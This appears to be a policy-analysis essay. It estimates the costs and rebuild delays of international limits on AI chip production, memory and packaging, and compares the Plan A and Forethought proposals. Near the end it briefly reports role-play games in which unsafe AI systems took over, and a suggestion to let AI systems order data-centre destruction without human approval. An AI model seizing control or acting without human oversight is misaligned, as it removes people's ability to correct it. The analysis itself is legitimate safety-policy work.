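Memory prices can rise steeply because a phone or server needs memory at almost any price. Roughly:

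price rise ≈ shortfall in supply ÷ price sensitivity

As an invented example, suppose that supply falls 10 percent short of demand and that a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by only 2 percent. The price would then have to rise by about 50 percent for demand to match supply. Memory makers' profits suggest that something like this has happened. On the July call, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7 percent.

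The shortage came from a surge in demand, while an agreement would cut supply. Both raise prices in much the same way, so the shortage is useful evidence of what a general limit on chipmaking would do. It also suggests that a limit on AI hardware alone would have the opposite effect.

### A ban on accelerators alone

If governments stopped only the production of AI accelerators, phone and laptop makers would no longer have to compete with AI companies for wafers, and memory makers could return their HBM lines to ordinary DRAM. By Micron's ratio, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B300 take up the wafer area of about 860 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Making a million fewer B300s would therefore free enough wafer area to supply about 70 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. Some older chips would also become easier to get, because AI data centres have caused a shortage of power-management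 chips, according to Wei.

Chipmakers would lose a large and fast-growing business. Accelerators will bring TSMC about $35 billion in 2026 if they made up 18 percent of its revenue in 2025 and their sales grow in line with the company's long-term forecast. TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to other customers, probably for less. Nvidia and the companies building AI data centres would lose far more.

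The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledge that a production ban would give up the value of new chips outside AI research and development. Users would lose AI services gradually, because existing chips would keep running until they failed. If 10 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, 59 percent would be left after five years and 35 percent after ten. If 20 percent failed each year, 33 percent would be left after five years and 11 percent after ten.

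Better software could make up for the lost chips. Astral Codex Ten says that the price of a given amount of AI-generated text falls by 98 percent a year. If software alone kept doubling each chip's output every year, total capacity would still grow by 60 percent a year at the higher failure rate. A treaty that also restricted research on algorithms, as MIRI's would, might stop most of those gains, and services would then become scarce and expensive within a few years.

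Even if today's services survived, people would miss out on whatever more accelerators would have made possible. This lost growth is probably the policy's largest economic cost, and the hardest to estimate. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until at least 2029.

### Output frozen at today's level

A freeze on all advanced output would probably hurt civilian users more than a ban on accelerators would, because AI companies could outbid them for the fixed supply. SemiAnalysis expects AI to displace nearly all phone and ordinary processor wafers at 3 nm in 2027, even though TSMC is adding capacity. If total 3 nm output stayed the same and AI's share rose from 60 to 86 percent, the number of wafers left for everyone else would fall by 65 percent.

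Some phone makers plan to move from 3 nm to 2 nm anyway. But the move depends on TSMC increasing its 2 nm capacity, which the company expects to more than double in 2027, according to AlphaSense. A freeze would prevent that increase, and phone makers would have to compete with AI companies for 2 nm wafers too.

Higher wafer prices alone would add little to the price of an expensive phone. Suppose a 3 nm wafer costs 20,000 dollars and holds 640 phone processors, of which 80 percent work. Each working processor then costs about 39 dollars to print. The increase of up to 15 percent that Beebom reports for late 2026 would add up to 6 dollars, and doubling the wafer price would add 39. The bigger problem is that paying more would not produce more wafers under a freeze, so some manufacturers would have to use older processors or sell fewer devices.

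A freeze would be much easier on civilians if a separate limit kept AI companies from taking the civilian share of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the combined computing power of new consumer hardware should double only by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. That implies growth of about 8 percent a year, part of which could come from making denser chips with the same number of wafers.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would not limit consumer chips unless their production was on course to reach about twice today's level. The project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production grew too much, governments could issue a limited number of tradable permits for making ordinary consumer chips, which would work like a tax. They could exempt chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

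### An end to EUV production

Ending EUV production would stop TSMC's 2, 3 and 5 nm lines, which brought in 69 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Devices already in use would keep working, so most people would notice only when they needed a new phone or laptop, though companies expanding their servers would notice sooner.

Advocates of dismantling the supply chain argue that consumers would lose little besides AI. Some good evidence for this is that Huawei already sells phones with processors that SMIC makes without EUV. Most people could still browse the web, watch videos and send messages on such a phone.

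The losses would be larger in energy efficiency and in the number of devices. SMIC's newest process has about half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm process. A phone processor with the same number of transistors would therefore take up twice the area, and each wafer would supply about half as many processors. TSMC expects its next generation after 2 nm to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. If earlier generations brought similar savings, a 7 nm chip would need nearly twice as much power as a 3 nm chip for the same work. Phone batteries would run down faster, and ordinary data centres would pay much more for electricity.

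Fabs would also need time to convert. If each 7 nm wafer takes about 100 immersion exposures, replacing today's roughly 490,000 advanced wafers a month with 7 nm wafers would occupy about 245 immersion machines at full speed, or 735 at a third of that speed. Fabs already own many of these machines, because DUV machines print most layers even on 3 nm wafers. But they would still have to buy more, install extra etching and deposition tools, and bring old processes back into production. Output would probably fall sharply for at least a year.

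Without EUV, memory makers could go back to older DRAM generations, but each wafer would hold fewer gigabytes. If that cut supply by 20 percent, prices would roughly double at the invented sensitivity of 0.2. Returning HBM lines to ordinary memory could make up for some or all of the loss. Consumers would therefore be worst off if EUV ended but companies could still make HBM on older equipment.

The advocates are roughly right about what one device could do, but too optimistic about how many devices companies could make and at what price. Their argument would be much weaker for a plan that also scrapped the older DUV machines, because fabs could not then make 7 nm chips instead.

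### What buyouts would cost

Governments could compensate the companies they closed, but it would be very expensive. TSMC was worth about $2 trillion at the share price 黃 reports for 15 October 2026. Buying the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost another $800 billion at $40,000 each, Astral Codex Ten's price for an H100. Used chips should be cheaper, although owners might demand more if they knew no replacements were coming.

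If governments banned only AI accelerators instead of limiting all advanced chips, they could pay chipmakers much less compensation, because the fabs would keep their other customers. Most claims would then come from Nvidia, its competitors and data-centre owners. Under either policy, buyouts would compensate shareholders but not people who had to pay more for a phone or lost an AI service they used at work.

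### How quickly a phone fab could switch

A fab that makes phone processors keeps its machines running, its engineers in practice and its suppliers in business. A state needs the same machines, engineers and suppliers to make AI processors, so limits that do less harm to civilian chip users also leave the state better prepared to rebuild frontier AI.

Chipmakers already move production between ordinary processors and AI accelerators. Wei says that TSMC works with its customers to divide wafers between them, and uses spare capacity at one node to support another. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that shifting a quarter of phone wafers at 3 nm would produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. At that rate, shifting all of them would produce about 2.8 million, nearly half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

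The time a switch takes depends on what the state has kept. Some of these figures are rough estimates:

| What the switch needs | Time if the state is prepared | Time if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design for the fab's process | None | Two to three years |
| Photomasks | None | One to three months |
| Processed wafers | Three to six months | Three to six months |
| HBM | None with a stockpile | A few months with stacking equipment, about a year or more without |
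| Packaging and shipping | About ten weeks | About a year or more to equip a plant, then ten weeks |

A state with a finished design, stored masks, HBM and a packaging line could ship its first accelerators in five to eight months. If it had to make new masks, it would need six to twelve months. An agreement could require states to destroy accelerator masks, but this would add only a short delay if the design files survived.

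Switching between companies would take much longer, because customers need years to redesign a chip for another foundry's process. A state that had lost access to TSMC and had only Intel's fabs could convert them quickly only if it already had a design for Intel's process.

### Limiting memory and packaging instead

Governments could leave phone fabs open and dismantle the equipment that makes HBM and the packaging equipment that joins it to AI processors. This would harm civilian chip users far less than closing fabs, because few of them use HBM and the memory lines could go back to making ordinary DRAM. It would affect AI directly. On the July call, Wei said packaging was already so scarce that it limited his customers' growth.

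The rules would have to define packaging carefully, because some laptop and server processors also consist of several dies in one package. A limit on package size would be practical. AlphaSense reports that TSMC makes packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is working on packages nine and fourteen times as large. A limit of one exposure area, about 860 square millimetres, would rule out the largest accelerators but allow phone processors, which are many times smaller. Some large server processors would need an exemption or a different design.

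The delay would probably be moderate. If a departing state needed 6 to 12 months to get new stacking and packaging tools, 3 to 6 months to install and qualify them, and about 2 months to package its first accelerators, the whole process would take 11 to 20 months. Its phone fabs could print the processors during that time. Without the limit, the switch would take 5 to 12 months, so the limit would add about 6 to 8 months, or more if the toolmakers refused to deliver.

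The delay could be shorter because a modest AI programme needs little packaging. A million accelerators a year need about 6,000 packaging wafers a month, or 5 percent of the 125,000 that TSMC is aiming for, according to Zeng. Between late 2023 and late 2025, TSMC added roughly 6,000 wafers of monthly capacity every three months. Inspectors would also have to cover other suppliers, since Intel offers a competing method, EMIB-T, which Wei welcomed as a way to relieve the shortage.

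Hidden stocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could shorten the delay. The 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought in late 2024 would be enough for 1.6 million accelerators with eight stacks each. A state with a similar stockpile would only need to rebuild its packaging. A state without one could build slower accelerators that use phone memory, as Huawei does.

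## How much rebuild time does each measure add?

Limits on chipmaking add no rebuild time for a state that already has enough accelerators, as the United States probably does. For a state that is short of chips, idling fabs or sealing their EUV machines would add roughly 6 to 17 months. Scrapping every EUV machine would add two to three years, and closing the toolmakers as well would add at least five. Governments would lose most of this added time if they let some EUV machines keep making chips for phones and laptops.

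### A simple model

The earlier formula for rebuild time uses four numbers. With all chips converted into H100s, they are:

- K is the computing power that frontier AI requires.
- S is the usable stock: the accelerators a departing state can get running, including any it seizes from monitored data centres on its territory.
- F is the number of accelerators it can make each year once production resumes. Whichever of wafers, HBM and packaging is scarcest sets the limit.
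- d is the delay between the decision to leave and the first new accelerators. It includes the months that wafers spend in the fab and in packaging.

If S is at least as large as K, the rebuild time is zero. Otherwise:

rebuild time = d + (K − S) ÷ F

Suppose K is 5 million and F is 10 million a year. A state with a stock of 8 million has a rebuild time of zero, because it could resume frontier AI at once even if other governments capped, sealed or destroyed its fabs. A state with a stock of 1 million is 4 million short. Making those takes 0.4 years, or about five months, so its rebuild time is d plus five months.

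Producing the equivalent of 10 million H100s a year takes few EUV machines. Nvidia's 2026 accelerators are each equivalent to almost four H100s on average, so that output would be about 2.6 million accelerators. At practical speeds, four EUV machines could print the processors, and about seven could print both the processors and the memory.

The formula assumes that output reaches F immediately. If output rose steadily from zero to 10 million a year over 18 months, making the missing 4 million would take about 13 months. If a lasting shortage of one part held F at 1 million a year, the state would need four years on top of d. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and HBM, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks in 2025, so a state that recovered its EUV machines but not its packaging plants could easily face such a shortage.

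### How large the stock is

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100s. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments of about 4.5 million H100s for the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would sell about 33 million H100s in 2026, bringing the total to about 48 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same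 growth in 2026 would bring the total to about 39 million. A range of 40 to 50 million for the end of 2026 therefore seems reasonable.

K is harder to estimate, but the computing power of a leading AI company is a useful guide. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that number tripled in a year, as OpenAI's spending on computing power has been tripling, DeepMind would now have 3 to 7.5 million, so 5 million is a plausible value for K. It may be somewhat high, because Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025 and still competed at the frontier.

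Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they have kept that share, they own 28 to 36 million H100s. Even if only half of those are in the United States, the country has around three times K. Much of this computing power serves customers or runs smaller companies' models, but a government that had left an agreement could requisition it. Fab limits would start to delay the United States only after governments had removed roughly 65 to 85 percent of these chips.

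An agreement that limited fabs but left existing chips alone would delay China but not the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought accelerators equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Huawei's production in 2026 would raise that to almost 3 million, not counting imports. China would still be about 2 million short of K, and at Huawei's current rate it would need more than two years to make the rest.

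Slow negotiations could matter more than the choice of measure. If talks took all of 2027 and sales kept growing at the same rate, companies would sell about 80 million more H100s, which is more than all the accelerators sold before 2027.

### The measures compared

These estimates apply to a state with 1 million H100s, so each rebuild time is d plus five months. They assume the state has kept an accelerator design, its photomasks, and memory and packaging plants that still work. Without limits, the state's fabs would already be shipping accelerators and d would be zero, so d is the time a measure adds.

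| Measure | Delay d, all advanced fabs closed | Rebuild time, all advanced fabs closed | Rebuild time, phone and laptop fabs left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on output | 6 to 10 months | 11 to 15 months | 10 to 13 months |
| Freeze on EUV deliveries | 6 to 10 months | 11 to 15 months | 10 to 13 months |
| Remote disabling | 6 to 10 months, plus the time to defeat the software | 11 to 15 months, plus that time | 10 to 13 months, plus that time |
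| EUV machines sealed for several years | 8 to 17 months | 13 to 22 months | 10 to 13 months |
| EUV machines scrapped, ASML still supplying | 2 to 3 years | 2.4 to 3.4 years | 10 to 13 months |
| EUV machines scrapped and toolmaker dismantled | 5 to 10 years with the old staff and designs, 10 to 15 or more without | 5.4 to 10.4 years, or 10.4 to 15.4 or more | 10 to 13 months at first |

A cap or a delivery freeze doesn't close any fabs, so the delays in the first two rows come from also idling the fabs. A cap that allowed some AI production would add even less time than the table shows, because the state would already have partly made accelerators in its fabs on the day it left the agreement.

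The last column hardly changes from row to row because a departing state could switch the exempt machines to making AI processors. Seven machines would be enough, although they would eventually wear out if the toolmaker were gone. Of these measures, only remote disabling lets civilian fabs run normally and still adds a delay when the state leaves, though the length of that delay is unknown.

Governments could limit civilian fabs to older immersion machines, but this would slow a rebuild less than it might seem. Huawei's accelerators, which SMIC makes without EUV, average about 0.6 H100s each. Making up a shortage of 4 million H100s would take about 6.8 million of these accelerators, or 270,000 wafers at 25 accelerators per wafer. If fabs had replaced all of today's advanced wafers with 7 nm ones, they could make that many in less than three weeks. Memory and packaging would delay the state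 for much longer than wafers would.

Removing the equipment that stacks HBM and packages accelerators is therefore more compatible with keeping phone fabs open. If d is 11 to 20 months, the rebuild time would be 16 to 25 months, slightly longer than if governments sealed every EUV machine and closed the phone fabs too.

### Chips that wear out

If all production stopped, the stock would shrink every year as chips failed. With a share w failing each year:

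stock after t years = S × (1 − w)^t

A stock of 8 million would fall below 5 million after about four and a half years at a failure rate of 10 percent a year, or about two years at 20 percent. An American stock of 32 million would take about 18 years at 10 percent, or about 8 years at 20 percent. Once the stock is too small, the rebuild time jumps from zero to more than d, because the state has to restart its fabs first.

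The failure rate is uncertain. Epoch AI calls the exact lifetime of AI hardware "a matter of controversy" and thinks that many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in use. Chips may also fail at a less steady rate than the formula assumes. At 2.5-fold growth a year, about 84 percent of the world's accelerators are less than two years old, so if every chip lasted exactly five years, 84 percent would still work three years after a halt, 60 percent after four and none after five. A halt would seem to have little effect for several years, and then the stock would collapse.

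### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce K. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the ratio of stock to need changes as follows:

next year's S/K = this year's S/K × g × (1 − w)

Progress exactly offsets chip failures when g equals 1 ÷ (1 − w), which is only 1.25 if 20 percent of chips fail each year and 1.11 if 10 percent do. If g is higher, a state gets closer to frontier AI every year, even though its chips are failing and it makes no new ones.

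For a state that starts with 1 million H100s when it needs 5 million, the wait until its old chips are enough would be:

| Yearly fall in K | 10 percent of chips fail each year | 20 percent of chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Factor of 2 | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Factor of 1.5 | 5.4 years | 8.8 years |
| Factor of 1.25 | 14 years | Never |
| Factor of 1.1 | Never | Never |

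MIRI's draft treaty cites algorithmic progress of a factor of three a year. At that rate, even the strictest limits on fabs would stop mattering in less than two years. But one reader of Plan A estimated that 90 percent of progress depends on scale. If that is right and a strict limit removed all of that part, the yearly factor would drop from 3 to about 1.12, and chip wear of 10 percent a year would almost exactly cancel it.

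The value of a production halt depends heavily on whether governments also slow research. Astral Codex Ten warns that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require measures that seem authoritarian, or a general slowdown of the economy. It also argues that agreements between states that distrust each other become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few computers.

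That point could arrive soon. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. If K started at 5 million H100s and fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10,000 in under six years. If it fell by a factor of 1.25 each year, reaching 10,000 would take about 28 years.

### What a secret project would have

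A departing state can also use any chips it has hidden. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that only about 1 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is outside large data centres. His group worked through a case in which China hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station and supplies it with smuggled chips.

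According to the group's replies to readers, that project would have about 500,000 H100s. Under Plan A, the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029 and use around half of them for AI research, so legal research would have 200 times as much computing power. The group thinks a secret project has about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being caught. It thinks the agreement is about five times as likely to dissolve or badly weaken by then.

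Half a million hidden H100s is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million chips were smuggled into China through 2025, and court cases and investigative reports alone account for nearly 300,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 3.36 million of the world's 20.2 million accelerators belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Kokotajlo argues that people who fear small secret projects should worry even more about large legal ones. If 100,000 chips could produce superintelligence in two years, a company with a giant data centre could probably do it in a few months. This is a good argument for regulating the large data centres first, but it is less reassuring about small secret projects once the large data centres have been dismantled.

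### Two to three years of warning

An essay posted online in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, proposes that governments choose a minimum warning time, called the breakout time, and design the whole agreement around it. This is the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The essay recommends a minimum of two to three years. Its model is the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb.

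The first of the essay's two main reasons for a target longer than Iran's one year is that AI progress speeds itself up. Today's AI models help researchers build their successors, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. The last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system could therefore take less time than the fifth before it, and is harder to predict. According to the essay, it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months.

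The other reason is that governments are slow, and many institutions hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The author wants them to have at least one real year to react, but admits this figure is somewhat arbitrary.

Breakout time is longer than rebuild time, because a state that has enough chips still has to develop the dangerous system:

breakout time ≈ rebuild time + research time

The author thinks AI is only one to two years from improving itself without human help at the current pace. A state with plenty of chips would therefore miss the target however strictly an agreement limited its fabs. With 1 million H100s and sealed EUV machines, the breakout time would be about two to four years. If phone fabs kept running, it would be about two to three years. These totals are probably too high, because researchers could start work on the chips they already had. Even so, they suggest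 that removing most existing chips would do more to reach the target than choosing the strictest measure against fabs.

Governments could also lengthen the research time by making everyone start from weaker models. The essay tentatively suggests destroying the weights (the files that contain a trained model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A limit on chips can partly substitute for this. In the essay's example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone published a more efficient algorithm, governments would lower the permitted level of AI or the number of chips.

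### Dry tinder

A larger stock makes the research go faster, but the simple model leaves this out and gives a rebuild time of zero for both 8 million and 800 million. Forethought bases its main objection to Plan A on this effect. It compares the data centres that states would build under the plan to dry tinder, which might help to manage a fire but would make it spread much faster if anyone lost control.

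The objection is based on the AI Futures Project's own numbers. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030, so what would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take less than a day. A defector could also use all the algorithms that the agreement had made public but banned.

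Some of these chips already exist. If a project with 5 million H100s needed a year, the same relationship implies that one with 32 million would need a little over three months. Limits on fabs would not slow the larger project if it used chips that had already been made.

Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's newer data centres. The United States would build its newer centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them coded messages. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would lose the computing power they had gained since signing.

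Forethought doubts that this would work in practice. A few days' delay in detecting a violation or destroying the data centres could be too long. The defector might also copy its improved AI elsewhere before losing the hardware. Above all, the other side might decide not to act. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. It would also have to destroy the fabs and the robots that could build new ones. One fix Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but require enormous trust in those systems.

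In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and that governments might lose their nerve, especially if the danger looked moderate. But he wants the costs to be high, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. He also expects other countries to spot a violation quickly, because companies would have to publish their research activity as it happened. And he thinks that even a failed Plan A would leave the world better prepared than the current race, because people would have had several more years to work on safety.

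Forethought's alternative is to stop building data centres and fabs, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If that agreement collapsed, states would have to build the hardware before they could use it. Kokotajlo says he would be "very happy" with such a variant, but he prefers Plan A for three reasons:

- Governments can destroy data centres, but they can't make people forget an algorithm.
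- New kinds of AI may break existing safety methods more often than larger versions of familiar ones do.
- Some safety methods might need ten times as much computing power, which is affordable only if the supply is growing.

Forethought accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer while an agreement holds. Its best argument for limiting chips anyway is that governments could reverse this choice more easily. They could start with few chips and add more later, but nobody would want to destroy data centres and fabs that had become worth trillions of dollars. This is a strong case for limiting chips first, provided that governments can also keep algorithmic progress slow. If they can't, K will fall and the existing stock of chips will become dangerous even if nobody builds more.

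### Would longer rebuild times make agreements steadier?

A long rebuild time helps only if it exceeds the time that other states need to notice, decide and act. If they need one month to notice a restart, six to agree on a response and six more for sanctions to hurt, the total is 13 months. A rebuild time of 10 months would then be too short, while three years would leave a comfortable margin. A government that expects sanctions to hurt well before it can finish rebuilding might not try.

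But a long rebuild time also makes it more valuable to finish first. Suppose two states could rebuild in 12 and 14 months. If both restarted together, the faster one would lead by two months. If stricter measures stretched both times sixfold, to six and seven years, it would lead by a year, and no other country would have comparable AI during that year. The slower state would have good reason to fear this and restart early. An agreement is therefore more stable if it makes rebuild times similar as well as long, but the differences between China and the United States make that difficult.

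Fear of AI might not stop governments from cheating. The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain expected that it would, but another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and each would still gain by going slightly above it. The proposer's better point was that, in a world without large data centres and robot factories, a state with a secret AI would have to build an industry before it could threaten anyone, and other states would probably notice. Under Plan A, it could try to take over existing data centres and factories.

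The AI Futures Project has run about 100 role-playing exercises on how an AI race might unfold, around ten of which began with an agreement like Plan A. The exercises with an agreement went better on average. But in roughly two games, the players restricted computing power without seeing what researchers did with it, and made little progress on safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and unsafe AI systems took over. The plan's own advocates ran these games, so they are weak evidence, but they show how a long delay can be wasted.

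The prospect of strict limits would also give states a reason to hide chips before signing an agreement. The stricter the agreement, the stronger that reason would be, because a secret cluster is worth more when few others remain. Smuggling makes hidden chips harder to prevent, because a government that does not know where all its country's chips are cannot prove that it has declared them all. For that reason, Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. He argues that, for an agreement, the Chinese government's ability to find China's chips matters more than the US government's ability to find them.
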